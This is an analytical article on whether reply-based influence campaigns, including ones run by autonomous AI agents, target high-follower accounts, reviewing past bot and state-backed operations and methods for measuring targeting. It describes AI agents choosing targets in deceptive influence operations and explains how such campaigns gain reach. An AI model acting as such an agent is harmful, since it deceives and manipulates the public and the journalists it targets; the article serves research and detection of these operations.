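# Do AI agents running reply campaigns target high-follower accounts?

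## Reply campaigns, reach and the accounts they address

An influence operation is an organised and usually deceptive attempt to change what people believe or do, and much of this activity now happens on social media. A reply campaign is an influence operation, or part of one, that works by posting replies or comments under other people's posts. The target is the account that a reply responds to or mentions by name. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the replying accounts and gives them their goal. Organic users are everyone else on the platform. Operators have long used social bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. AI agents are a more recent tool. They are language models that act on their own, for example by reading a feed and deciding what to answer.

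A new account has no followers to read its ordinary posts, but it can reach people by replying to them. In January 2010, days before a special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, nine Twitter accounts appeared within fifteen minutes of one another and began to attack the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. According to *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017), the accounts sent 929 tweets addressed to 573 users in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that presented a Coakley speech out of context. Twitter suspended all nine accounts, but 143 of the recipients retweeted the message. Mustafaraj and Metaxas estimated an audience of 61,732 from the retweeters' followers.

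That figure is an estimate of reach, the number of people who see a message. The estimate is generous because it counts followers whether or not they were looking at Twitter that evening. It also does not measure how many of those people changed their minds about Coakley.

### From posting to being seen

On X (formerly Twitter), a reply can reach people by several routes, most of which reach few people. The target gets a notification, but if the target does not follow the replier, the reply appears only in the notifications tab and never in the home timeline, according to X's *About replies and mentions*. Prominent people may not see it there either. X's *About the Notifications timeline* describes filters that mute notifications from certain types of accounts, and X may prompt any account that suddenly receives a lot of attention to adjust them.

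Replies also gain little reach through other users' timelines. According to *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018), when Alice retweeted Bob on Twitter at the time, all of her followers received the tweet, but when she replied to him, only Bob and people who followed both of them saw the reply. If Alice had no followers, only Bob would see it. Other users who opened Bob's post might still find the reply by scrolling down the thread.

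A reply's place in the thread depends on a ranking system described in X's *Conversations Recommendations*. The system first takes candidates from a cache of up to 3,200 of the most recent replies to a post. For longer conversations, a search index adds the 800 replies that its own model ranks highest. Some posts draw more than 100,000 replies, so a reply to one of them can drop out before the main scoring begins. Machine-learning models then predict how likely the reader is to like, answer, repost, mute or report each remaining reply. The reply's score is a weighted average of these predictions, and X tunes the weights to increase the time users spend active. Product rules then sort the replies into groups. Replies from accounts the reader follows and replies the post's author has answered come first, followed by those from verified accounts and then everyone else's. The score decides the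 order within each group. Abusive replies go to a separate section, and the reader has to press a button to see what X labels "probable spam".

Facebook ranks comments in a similar way. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, puts the reader's own comments, friends' comments and the author's comments near the top, scores the rest for relevance and popularity, and demotes comments that look like spam. Owners of small profiles can turn the ranking off, but owners of profiles with a large following cannot, so comments on those profiles are always ranked.

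The target's response can change how far the reply spreads. The target can hide the reply, though readers can still open hidden replies through an icon, or restrict who may answer, which X allows even midway through a conversation. If the target answers, the reply moves up the thread. If the target reshares it, it reaches the target's own followers outside the thread. The target is then an amplifier, an account that can carry a message to many more people by resharing, answering or reporting on it. An account can amplify a message without approving of it. The journalist John Carney, one recipient of the Coakley tweets, retweeted the message with the comment "Wow! Political Tweetbots!" He removed the link, but his followers still read the accusation.

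### Four reasons to reply to a prominent account

The simplest reason to target a well-known account is to reach its audience. Its posts draw readers to the thread, and some of those readers will see a reply placed high enough, whether or not the account holder notices it.

An operator may instead want the target to reshare the reply, in which case the reply is in effect addressed to one person and the thread's other readers hardly matter. Shao and colleagues found that likely bots tended to mention users with many followers, and they suggest as a possible explanation that the operators hoped these users would pass the links on. Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote the study, told Science News in *How Twitter bots get people to spread fake news* that a single popular account's retweet can make a story "kind of mainstream". Reshares from obscure accounts can add up as well. In the Coakley episode,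 143 retweeters had a combined audience of 61,732, an average of about 430 followers each if those followings did not overlap.

Replies can also make an opinion look common. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that people adjust their views to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence, so many apparently independent voices can sway them even when each voice adds nothing new. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier investigation of accounts working for Serbian President Aleksandar Vučić and his party. These accounts flooded opposition parties' posts with negative comments to make the opposition look unpopular. Such a campaign needs some onlookers, but its success depends on how much of the thread it fills, and a thread is easier to fill when few other people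 are replying.

The remaining reason is to pressure or harass the target. In October 2019 Daryl Morey, then general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted an image supporting Hong Kong's protesters. Over the following week, thousands of troll accounts affiliated with the Chinese state replied to him, according to press reports cited in *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023). The accounts attacked Morey personally and pushed narratives about Chinese sovereignty. Morey apologised after the attacks, although the timing alone does not show that the replies prompted his apology. Linvill and Warren treat the episode as an attempt to make an idea less prominent, and drawing more readers to the tweet would have worked against that aim.

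Hostile repliers also seem to target individuals more than organisations. *Shooting the Messenger?* (2025), a study of abuse on Twitter around an election, found that individual journalists received twice as many hostile messages as the accounts of the outlets they worked for. The study counted hostile messages in general, not those from one organised campaign, but anger at individuals seems to explain the pattern better than a wish to reach more readers.

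Of the four motives, only borrowing an audience and winning a reshare are attempts to gain reach. Investigators have difficulty telling the motives apart because all four can lead to the same accounts. Journalists and politicians have audiences, can reshare, attract onlookers and are worth intimidating. A single tactic can also serve several motives. Pote and colleagues define a coordinated reply attack as a group of accounts working together to flood a target's posts with replies, and they list overwhelming the target, pushing a narrative and generating engagement among its purposes. They counted any tweet that drew five or more direct replies from accounts Twitter had tied to influence operations, a threshold they call arbitrary. Such a count can show that several accounts converged on a post, but not whether they did so to reach its audience.

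### Follower count as a stand-in for reach

Follower count is a convenient measure of an account's prominence because it appears on the profile, can be compared across accounts, and is available in older datasets that lack view counts. Twitter introduced view counts only in 2022 and restricted researchers' access to its data interface in 2023. Shao and colleagues measured influence by follower count and noted that others often do the same.

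Follower count is only a rough measure of reach, however. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) divided each post's views by its author's follower count for about nine million original posts on the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. The ratio spanned nine orders of magnitude. Some of that spread is the ordinary difference between viral and unnoticed posts, but typical results also differed between accounts of comparable popularity. The median post by the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, drew 0.084 views per follower, while the median for the Russian outlet RT was 0.0069. At those rates, a typical post would get 8,400 views from an account with 100,000 followers and 6,900 from an account with a million, so an agent that targeted the larger account would reach a smaller audience.

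Posts with links to outside websites also had a lower median ratio, about one-eighth that of posts without links in the Ukraine data and about one-quarter in the election data. Galeazzi and colleagues could not inspect the ranking algorithm, so they infer its role from these patterns.

How far followers predict reach also depends on the platform. Most TikTok views come from a recommendation feed that shows videos to people who do not follow the creator. For that reason, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, describe a post's reach as only loosely tied to its author's follower count. Bluesky's default feed lists posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) analysed 173 million interactions by 1.1 million users and found that 74.5% involved content posted or reshared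 by an account the user followed. Followers should therefore matter more to a replier on Bluesky, although the study counted interactions, and many people read without interacting.

All these figures are for the target's post. A reply reaches only the readers who open the thread and scroll far enough to see it, and that share can shrink as more replies are posted.

### Who or what chooses the target

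An operator can write the list of accounts to target. Software may then compose and schedule every reply, but the pattern of targets reflects only the operator's judgement.

A fixed rule can select recipients without a list of names. Mustafaraj and Metaxas concluded that the Coakley accounts found their recipients by keyword, a common spamming technique at the time, because 96% of the recipients had tweeted about the Senate race in the four hours before the replies began. The rule selected Carney and hundreds of other people because they had used the keywords, regardless of how prominent they were. An operator who wanted prominent targets could add a minimum number of followers, and that preference would again be the operator's own.

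In a reply campaign run by an AI agent, the model can choose which posts to answer. The operator gives it a goal and the platform supplies a feed, but nobody tells it which accounts, or what kind of account, to prefer. The question of whether AI agents target high-follower accounts is about this case, because when the operator provides a list or a rule, those instructions already determine the targets.

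Evidence from earlier campaigns may not fully apply to AI agents. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) reviews research on past operations and describes human and automated accounts that followed scripts, with little adaptive strategy. A machine-written reply also doesn't show that a machine chose its target. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, distinguish campaigns that use AI to produce content, centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, and groups of agents that coordinate and adapt. They find no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people contribute strategic judgement and local knowledge while models produce content in volume and translate it. Either people or models could choose the targets in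 such operations.

X's developer rules allow an automated account to reply only to users who engaged with it first, and they require X's approval before anyone deploys AI-generated replies. Bots that follow these rules do not choose their targets, so their replies are not evidence of whether reply campaigns target high-follower accounts.

Which accounts an agent chooses depends on what its operator has told it and on what it has seen happen, so the question has three parts. The first is whether agents choose prominent accounts unprompted, when they have a goal such as supporting a candidate but no instructions about audiences. Answering this requires an exposure baseline, meaning the posts an agent could have answered, weighted by how likely it was to see them. If large accounts write 60% of the posts in an agent's feed and receive 60% of its replies, the replies reflect the makeup of the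 feed and show no preference by the agent.

Another part of the question is whether agents choose prominent accounts when the operator tells them to seek reach. The agent then has to estimate which accounts will produce it, and follower count is often the most visible clue. The formal version of this task is influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a few starting accounts so that a message spreads as far as possible. Choosing the accounts with the most followers is a rule of thumb for that problem, and it may be a poor one.

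Finally, an agent that can see how many views and reshares its earlier replies got may change which accounts it targets. If its replies under celebrities' posts go unseen, it could shift towards mid-sized accounts with quieter threads. But a single reshare by a celebrity might make up for hundreds of unread replies, and an agent that had seen this happen once could keep replying to celebrities.

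## Whom reply campaigns addressed before AI agents

Between May 2016 and March 2017, Shao and colleagues collected every public tweet that linked to any of 120 websites with a record of publishing misinformation. They collected 13.6 million tweets and 389,569 articles. To find out whom such tweets addressed, they examined those that linked to one of the 1,000 most widely spread articles and also mentioned or replied to somebody. They split the senders into three groups by bot score, which estimates how automated an account is on a scale from 0 to 1. The group with the highest scores addressed users with more followers than the other groups did, by both median and average.

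The median matters here because a few tweets at one celebrity can raise the average. One account in the data tagged Donald Trump 19 times while spreading a single false story alleging that illegal immigrants had cast millions of votes.

However, senders in every group tended to mention popular users, so the groups differed only in degree. The result also concerns a small part of the traffic, since most articles from these sites spread through original tweets and retweets, and few through replies. The comparison also combines replies with mentions. An ordinary tweet that mentions Trump does not appear under Trump's posts, so an operator who wanted to appear there would have had to reply.

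### What a bot score can support

The scores come from Botometer, a classifier that the same laboratory developed. It was trained on tens of thousands of accounts known to be bots or humans, and it uses more than a thousand features of an account's profile, language, timing and contacts. In tests, a randomly chosen bot received a higher score than a randomly chosen human about 94% of the time.

Many accounts are partly automated, so no clear line separates bots from people. Shao and colleagues accept this, but their targeting comparison does not need a line because it only ranks senders from less to more automated. It would be more damaging if Botometer mistook very active people for bots, because the study would then have found only that the most active partisans tag celebrities. Shao and colleagues tested for this and found that an account's level of activity did not explain its score.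 They also repeated their analyses with different cut-offs between bot and human and reached the same conclusions.

Some of Botometer's features describe the networks through which an account's messages spread. If the people an account mentions affect its score, frequently tagging famous users could make the account look like a bot, and the comparison would be partly circular. A high score is also not evidence that an account belonged to a campaign, since people automate accounts for many reasons.

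A second study, *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018), examined about 3.6 million tweets from the days around Catalonia's independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Its classifier, using ten features of account metadata, labelled nearly one user in three as a bot. Shao and colleagues had put the figure at 6% for accounts that shared low-credibility articles. The two studies looked at different conversations, so the gap does not prove either classifier wrong, but it makes the bots they identified hard to compare.

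Stella and colleagues focused on a core of users with strong ties, where one user had retweeted the other and had also replied to or mentioned them. For each human in this core, they counted contacts from bots and contacts from other humans. The two counts tended to rise together, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation vanished in randomised versions of the network. They concluded that bots, themselves at the edges of the network, strategically targeted its best-connected humans.

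The correlation shows only that bots contacted the same people that humans contacted. A crude bot that retweeted whatever was already popular would do the same. The comparison with randomised networks rules out chance as an explanation, but not imitation. The study also measured popularity by incoming contacts rather than followers.

Very little of the bots' contact with humans was through replies. Retweets made up 74% of what bots directed at humans and mentions made up 25%, which leaves about 1% for replies. Bots wrote 38.8% of all replies in the data but only 23.6% of the posts, which Stella and colleagues interpret as a preference for targeted responses. Both sets of figures can be right only if replies were rare in this conversation or bots sent many of theirs to other bots. The study is therefore better evidence about whom bots retweeted than about whom they replied to.

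### Russian trolls and the accounts they answered first

Researchers can avoid guessing which accounts are bots by starting from accounts that a platform has already tied to an operation. Twitter released data on accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation affiliated with the Russian government that ran fake American personas around the 2016 election. Some personas supported Trump and opposed immigration. Others were left-wing, and many of those posed as black activists.

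Linvill and Warren (2020), in *Engaging with others*, found that these accounts replied to outsiders mostly when the accounts were new. Such replies fell from about 15% of a political persona's tweets to less than 5% over its first 1,000 tweets. Replies peaked in autumn 2015, and the right-wing personas had a second burst in summer 2016, after the IRA had introduced a new set of them earlier that year. This timing suggests that replying depended on the accounts' age rather than on events. According to Linvill and Warren, the new accounts replied to prominent members of the communities they were trying to join.

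Once the personas were established, they gained followers with a mixture of their own posts and retweets. In September and October 2016 they changed again, and retweets of accounts outside the operation made up more than 90% of the political personas' output. Over the following months they retweeted more than 100,000 different accounts, most of which were small, unverified and already agreed with the persona. Linvill and Warren suggest that the IRA wanted to make these people more prominent, which would mean it was now amplifying others instead of looking for accounts to amplify its own posts.

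Whether an account counts as prominent also depends on the community it is compared with. Linvill and Warren compared the IRA's targets with accounts that ordinary users had retweeted or replied to, sampled from two million tweets that mentioned Trump or Clinton in the first week of October 2016. The IRA's targets had fewer followers and were less often verified. The difference was larger for replies than for retweets. Ordinary users replied to bigger accounts than they retweeted, while the IRA's personas showed no consistent difference between the two.

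This conflicts with the Shao study's result for bots, in which the most automated senders addressed larger accounts than other senders did. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the difference. The comparison tweets named a presidential candidate a month before an election, so they probably include many replies to the candidates themselves and to national news outlets. The IRA had sent most of its replies a year earlier and on a wider range of subjects. The follower counts also date from January 2019 and cover only accounts that still existed then, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But many of the accounts the IRA answered were sizeable, and someone who saw only a list of them could easily have concluded that it favoured large accounts.

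Even this comparison does not provide an exposure baseline, because nobody knows which posts the IRA's staff saw when they chose whom to reply to.

### State-backed campaigns in Twitter's archives

Pote and colleagues studied a much larger collection, the 43 datasets on state-backed operations that Twitter released between October 2018 and December 2021. In these datasets, 44,425 accounts sent 17.9 million replies to 15.3 million tweets by 1.76 million targets. They found that the operations mainly targeted influential people such as journalists, politicians, officials and news media, but this finding applies only to coordinated reply attacks, meaning tweets that met the five-reply threshold.

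Only 15,016 targets (0.85%) and 96,041 tweets (0.63%) met that threshold. The published totals imply that these tweets received at least 480,000 replies, or 2.7% of the total, because each received at least five. They received at most about 2.7 million, or 15%, because each of the other 15.2 million tweets received at least one. At least five in every six replies therefore went to tweets that were not under coordinated attack by this definition. Pote and colleagues give no follower counts for the 1.75 million people who received only these scattered replies.

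The attacked accounts had a median of 22,540 followers, about 200 times the median of 114 for the ordinary users who replied to the same tweets. That is still well below a celebrity's following, and two-thirds of the attacked accounts were unverified.

These figures describe only the 5,983 attacked accounts that were still online when Pote and colleagues looked them up. Twitter had suspended another 5,041, and the researchers could not find 3,992, so the median leaves out 60% of the attacked accounts. If the missing accounts tended to have fewer followers than those still online, the true median is lower.

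Pote and colleagues looked up the occupations of targets in two campaigns. The Serbian campaign for President Vučić had 1,175 targets, the most of any campaign, including 102 journalists, 99 state officials, 76 news organisations and 43 politicians. The Egyptian campaign had 372 targets, including 67 news organisations, 52 journalists and 29 state officials. These were the largest identifiable groups, but they made up 27% of the Serbian targets and 40% of the Egyptian ones. The rest included people in other occupations and accounts whose profiles had too little information to classify.

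The two campaigns also differed in where their targets were. More than half of the Serbian campaign's targets, about 648, were in Serbia, and most of the others were elsewhere in the Balkans. The Egyptian campaign's targets were spread across several countries, with 74 in Saudi Arabia, 39 in Egypt, 36 in the United Arab Emirates, 30 in Qatar and 26 in Yemen. The Serbian accounts sent supportive messages as well as derisive ones, so a list of the officials they addressed may include both allies and opponents.

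Operators seem to have chosen tweets to attack by subject at least as much as by account size. In the Serbian campaign, the attacked tweets tended to concern Vučić, the 2017 election, anti-government protests and relations with Kosovo. Across all the campaigns, the typical target had only one tweet attacked, with a median of eight coordinated replies and a median delay of three hours. An operator seeking an account's audience would have had reason to attack that account again. However, 54 tweets each received more than 1,000 coordinated replies.

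The operations don't appear to have picked their targets' most popular posts, either. For 1,507 of the targets, Pote and colleagues compared attacked tweets with tweets the same people posted after the last coordinated reply. The attacked tweets had fewer likes (a median of 250 against 420) and slightly fewer retweets (75 against 84). They had more replies (31 against 22), though the coordinated replies could account for most of that difference. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an account may have gained followers by the time of the later tweets, and Pote and colleagues used only later tweets with at least five replies.

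### Replies to presidents and broadcasters

Some networks concentrated on the very largest accounts. *Reply All* (Serrato and Schafer, 2020), a joint report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, studied Twitter accounts that supported the Chinese Communist Party. ISD started with 828,646 followers of two Chinese officials, then downloaded the tweets of 5,156 accounts that had appeared between 13 and 23 March 2020, around the time Chinese officials rebuked Trump for the phrase "China Virus".

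Nearly 65% of the 445,570 tweets were replies. More than 800 accounts had replied at least 100 times, and dozens had sent hundreds of replies to a single account in short bursts. The main recipients were Trump, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, other American diplomats, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen, and news organisations including the BBC, Voice of America, Deutsche Welle and the New York Times. Many of the replies were insults. The accounts also replied to Chinese officials and state media, mostly with praise.

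Different groups of accounts seem to have had different targets. One group replied mainly to American officials, another to English-language news media, and a third to the Chinese-language accounts of foreign broadcasters and to Tsai and the US embassy in China. Some accounts sent identical text to several targets. Serrato and Schafer take this as a sign of coordination, but they do not attribute the network to any state.

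These targets all had enormous audiences, but they were also the people and outlets at the centre of the argument. Among the accounts that Chinese government and state media accounts mentioned most during the same months, Trump ranked fourth and Pompeo sixth, even though the state accounts were openly labelled and didn't need anyone else's audience. Anyone defending China's handling of the pandemic that spring had a reason to address the two men, whatever their follower counts. The analysis of groups also left out every account that had received fewer than 50 replies, so it could not have detected a habit of replying to smaller accounts.

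### Newsrooms and fact-checkers

Since at least September 2023, a pro-Russian campaign known as Operation Overload or Matryoshka has regularly replied to institutional accounts, which belong to organisations or offices such as newsrooms, ministries and fact-checking groups. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign information manipulation, described the method in a report on the government website Vie publique. One group of accounts on X, which VIGINUM calls seeders, posts a fake. A second group, the quoters, shares the seeder's post in replies to media outlets, public figures and fact-checkers, and urges them to check whether the fake is true. The fakes are often short videos that carry the logo of a real broadcaster.

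*Operation Overload* (2024), a report by the Finnish disinformation research company CheckFirst, counted nearly 2,400 tweets promoting fake content to more than 800 organisations, or about three tweets each, far too few to fill a thread. The operators also sent newsrooms more than 200 emails with links to the same content. CheckFirst argues that they wanted to waste journalists' and fact-checkers' time and get them to publish debunks, which would carry the false claims to a wider audience.

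Follower counts matter little for either purpose. A fact-checking group with a few thousand followers still has staff whose time an operator can waste and a website that other journalists read. Many of these organisations would rank low on a list of potential targets sorted by followers. None of the reports on Operation Overload compares the follower counts of its targets with those of similar organisations it left alone, so the reports don't show whether the operators also preferred newsrooms with more followers.

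The campaign kept growing after CheckFirst exposed it. Between September 2024 and its third report on the operation, CheckFirst recorded more than 700 further emails and nearly 600 different fakes, many of them made with AI. By then the operators had spread to Bluesky and TikTok, and on X they were paying existing networks to amplify their material.

Some targets learned to recognise the messages. Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking organisation, first noticed suspicious tags on X in August 2023, and emails followed soon after. In SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Faktograf's staff say they took the first few for genuine enquiries. Fact-checkers in Serbia and Montenegro described similar emails, full of words like "scandal" and "shock". Those sent to the Serbian fact-checkers were always in English. The fact-checkers warned one another, sent examples to CheckFirst and began to ignore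 the messages. SEECheck reports that the campaign's effect on them then declined sharply.

The Matryoshka campaign is still running. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) identified 141 different videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026, which made false accusations against 53 politicians. It describes replying to media organisations, fact-checkers and journalists as a typical tactic of the campaign, along with tagging their accounts and sending mass emails. In November 2026 the campaign turned to Spain's general election with fake reports in the style of El País, Reuters and Euronews, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

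### Whether the targets passed the messages on

The highest measured rate of amplification comes from the 2010 campaign against Martha Coakley, in which a quarter of the recipients retweeted the message. The recipients were already tweeting about the race, so they were unusually likely to care about an accusation against one of the candidates. They were also not a selection of prominent people, so the rate is weak evidence of what a well-known journalist would do with a stranger's reply.

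Operation Overload got a different kind of amplification, through articles about its fakes. By June 2024, CheckFirst had found more than 250 fact-checks and other articles that mentioned them, and it concluded that the campaign had achieved its goals. The count supports that conclusion if the operators wanted to occupy fact-checkers, because the articles took a lot of work. It is weaker evidence if they wanted people to believe the claims, because an article that calls a video fake does much less to persuade people than a reshare. CheckFirst now urges journalists to describe the wider campaign whenever they report on one of its fakes, so that they do not simply spread the claim.

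Reshares by prominent accounts were much rarer. ISD examined 135 pieces of Overload content from early 2025 and found that most had attracted little engagement. ISD's *Stolen voices* identifies one post on X that attracted substantial engagement from organic users, a video falsely claiming that the US Agency for International Development had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. The video drew more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account and then other large accounts shared it. Elon Musk was among those who reposted it, according to City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025).

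There is no evidence that the campaign got this amplification by targeting large accounts. ISD describes the accounts as unrelated to the campaign, and neither report of the episode mentions a reply to Musk or to the conspiracy account. Both may have just come across the video. Operators still hope for such amplification, and Joseph Bodnar of ISD said that "if one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win".

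The Alliance for Securing Democracy noticed several cases in which Chinese diplomats engaged with suspicious accounts, some of which Twitter later suspended, but Serrato and Schafer could not tell whether this was coincidence or coordination. Pote and colleagues studied archives of state-backed operations and found that the operations' replies to the tweets they attacked averaged 0.63 retweets, compared with 0.31 for ordinary users' replies to the same tweets. The operations' own accounts may have added the extra retweets, since the Serbian campaign, which provided most of the targets in this comparison, was known for boosting its own posts.

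View counts can mislead in a similar way. In June 2024, Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates Western news outlets, published 1,366 posts on X and used many other accounts to push them in replies to other people's posts. Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* reports that the posts gathered more than 4.66 million views. That is about 3,400 views per post, and the total is only slightly higher than that of the single Overload video about celebrities in Ukraine. Some responses looked authentic, which suggests that a few posts reached people outside the network, but the totals do not show whether any of the accounts that received the replies passed them on.

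The most successful posts of state-backed campaigns got most of their reach from an audience outside the campaigns' known networks. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026), which analyzed 25 million tweets from seven such campaigns, found that the campaigns' own accounts supplied between 0.10% and 5.31% of the reach of their top-performing posts. The study could not determine whether the outside audience consisted of ordinary users or undetected coordinated accounts.

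## How to tell whether targets were chosen for reach

Researchers who studied past campaigns could describe the accounts that received replies, but not the posts that the repliers saw and didn't answer. Without those posts, nobody can tell whether an operator preferred large accounts. To find out, an analyst has to collect the campaign's replies, work out which posts each replying account could have answered at the time, and compare the ones it answered with the ones it didn't. The analyst then has to check whether something other than reach explains any difference.

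A high median follower count among the targets is a poor substitute for that comparison. Platforms show large accounts' posts to many people, so an account that replied at random to the posts it was shown would mostly reply to large accounts. Suppose 900 small accounts each write a post that gets 100 views, and 100 large accounts each write one that gets 10,000. The large accounts wrote a tenth of the posts but received 92% of the views.

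Comparing a campaign's targets with all posts on the same topic can exaggerate its preference for large accounts, because a post nobody saw counts as much as one a million people saw. In an invented example, the campaign's targets have a median of 200,000 followers, while the median across all posts is 2,000, a hundredfold difference. Weighting each post by its views raises the second median to 150,000, which means that half of all views went to posts by accounts smaller than that. Someone who replied at random to posts they came across would have targets of about that size. The campaign's median is only 1.3 times as large, and a slight difference in subject matter could account for that.

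### Rebuilding the feed

The view-weighted median is a crude exposure baseline because it describes what the average user saw, and the campaign's accounts may have had quite different feeds. An analyst can get a better baseline by setting up test accounts that follow the same people as the campaign's accounts and recording what the platform shows them. If the replier is an AI agent in the analyst's own experiment, exposure doesn't need to be estimated, because the log of the agent's feed contains every post it could have answered.

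Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, studied X's recommendations around the 2024 US election by running 120 test accounts for six weeks and collecting 9.79 million tweets. A quarter of the accounts followed nobody, and the rest followed news outlets and politicians. More than half of the tweets shown to the accounts that followed others came from people they did not follow, so a list of the accounts a replier follows would leave out the sources of much of its feed.

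Ye and colleagues also weighted each tweet by its position, since people read the top of a feed more than the bottom. For a feed of 500 tweets, they estimated the chance that a user sees the tweet at position *r* as 1.009 × e^(−0.012*r*). The chance is close to 1 at the top and halves every 58 positions, falling to about 0.3 at position 100. They chose the curve so that the first fifth of the feed gets 70% of the attention, a figure taken from research on how views are distributed across TikTok and YouTube videos. Nobody had measured that share on X, so an analyst who uses the curve should also try steeper and flatter ones. With these weights, exposure to recommended accounts had an average Gini coefficient above 0.45, where 0 means every account gets equal exposure and 1 means a single account gets all of it.

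The ranking system can greatly change the baseline, even for the same user. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users in February 2023. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Elon Musk's tweets appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. Exposure was also more concentrated on a few accounts in the algorithmic feeds, which scored 0.46 on a measure of concentration, compared with 0.24 for the chronological feeds.

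The algorithm did not favour all large accounts, however. Six news organisations, including the New York Times, CNN and the BBC, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of them were in the top ten in the algorithmic feeds. An analyst who assumed that exposure rises with followers would therefore put too many newsroom posts in the baseline. A campaign that replied often to newsrooms might then appear to have no preference for them.

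Personalised feeds cause a further problem, which *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) calls choice set confounding. A hotel website shows people hotels that already suit them, and many then book the cheapest. A model fitted to those bookings exaggerates how much people care about price, because the website has already filtered for their other preferences. Similarly, if X fills an account's feed with posts about one election, the posts hardly differ in topic, so follower count can appear to determine which ones the account answers.

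Tomlinson and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to choices from sets that the chooser was unlikely to be offered, or by adding the chooser's characteristics to the model. Both methods require the analyst to know what information the recommender used about the chooser, which outsiders rarely know for an account X has suspended.

A baseline can also hide targeting. If an operator sets up an account to follow 500 celebrities, the account can reply at random within its feed and show no preference for high-follower accounts relative to that feed, even though the operator has already chosen celebrities. The analyst should therefore examine whom the accounts followed separately. For accounts that find posts by searching, the baseline should be the search results. It makes sense to report the answer under each plausible baseline, since the choice of baseline changed the result from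 100 to 1.3 in the invented campaign.

### A model of the choice

Comparing medians takes account of one feature at a time, but posts by large accounts also tend to have more likes and may be closer to the campaign's subject. A discrete choice model separates these influences by treating every reply as a selection of one post from those on offer. Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to grow a graph*, developed this approach for the question of whom people follow, and it carries over to replies with little change. Each post gets a score:

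score = *a* × ln(followers) + *b* × ln(1 + engagement) + *c* × topic fit − *d* × age in hours

Engagement is the number of likes, reposts and replies the post had just before the campaign's reply. Topic fit runs from 0 for an unrelated post to 1 for a post squarely on the campaign's subject. The chance that the account answers a particular post is then

chance = *w* × e^score ÷ (the sum of *w* × e^score over all the posts on offer)

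where *w* is the estimated chance that the account saw the post. Software finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that make the observed replies most likely.

The analyst can use a random sample of unanswered posts, which gives the same estimates on average as the full set. Overgoor and colleagues drew 24 unchosen alternatives at random for each choice. An analyst who instead draws posts in proportion to *w* should leave *w* out of the formula, or exposure will count twice.

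The follower coefficient *a* has a convenient meaning. At 0, an account with a million followers is no more likely to get a reply than an account with a thousand, if their posts are otherwise alike and equally visible. At 1, the chance is proportional to followers, so the larger account is a thousand times as likely to get one. Here is an invented result for a campaign with several thousand replies:

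| Feature of the post | Coefficient | Effect when the other features are equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author's followers (log) | 0.10 | Ten times the followers makes a reply 1.26 times as likely |
| Engagement before the reply (log) | 0.30 | Ten times the engagement makes a reply twice as likely |
| Topic fit (0 to 1) | 2.3 | A perfect fit is ten times as likely to get a reply as an unrelated post |
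| Age in hours | −0.35 | Each extra hour makes a reply 30% less likely |

Suppose a politician with a million followers wrote a post five hours ago that has 1,000 likes and a topic fit of 0.2. A local reporter with 10,000 followers wrote one an hour ago that has 100 likes and a topic fit of 0.9. The politician's higher follower and like counts together raise the relative chance of a reply by a factor of about 3, but the post's greater age and weaker fit lower it by a factor of 20. If the account saw both posts, it was about six times as likely to answer the reporter as the politician.

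If the standard error of the follower coefficient is 0.04, the data are compatible with anything from 0.02, which is practically no preference, to 0.18, which means an account with ten times the followers is 1.5 times as likely to get a reply. That range is too narrow if one operator directed all the replying accounts, because thousands of replies may then reflect only a few decisions.

Leaving a feature out of the model can make popularity look more important than it is. Overgoor and colleagues fitted their model to 20,000 new follows on the photo-sharing site Flickr and got a follower coefficient of 1.149. It fell to 0.715 when they added whether the chooser already followed someone who followed the target. They also generated an artificial network in which popularity played no part and half the links went to friends of friends. A model without the friend-of-friend option attributed 45%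 of the links to popularity. For replies, omitting topic fit probably distorts the results most, because journalists and politicians post so much about the subjects campaigns focus on.

Engagement is harder to interpret, because an operator who wants reach might ignore follower counts and reply to whatever is already spreading. That motive would appear in *b* and not in *a*. The analyst should fit the model with and without engagement. If *a* is large without engagement and near zero with it, the campaign was choosing posts that were already spreading, and large accounts received replies because their posts were among them.

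A single follower coefficient can also miss a preference that doesn't rise or fall steadily with follower count. An operator who favoured accounts with 10,000 to 100,000 followers, and avoided both smaller and larger ones, could produce a coefficient near zero. Estimating a separate coefficient for each range of follower counts would reveal the preference.

### Testing other explanations

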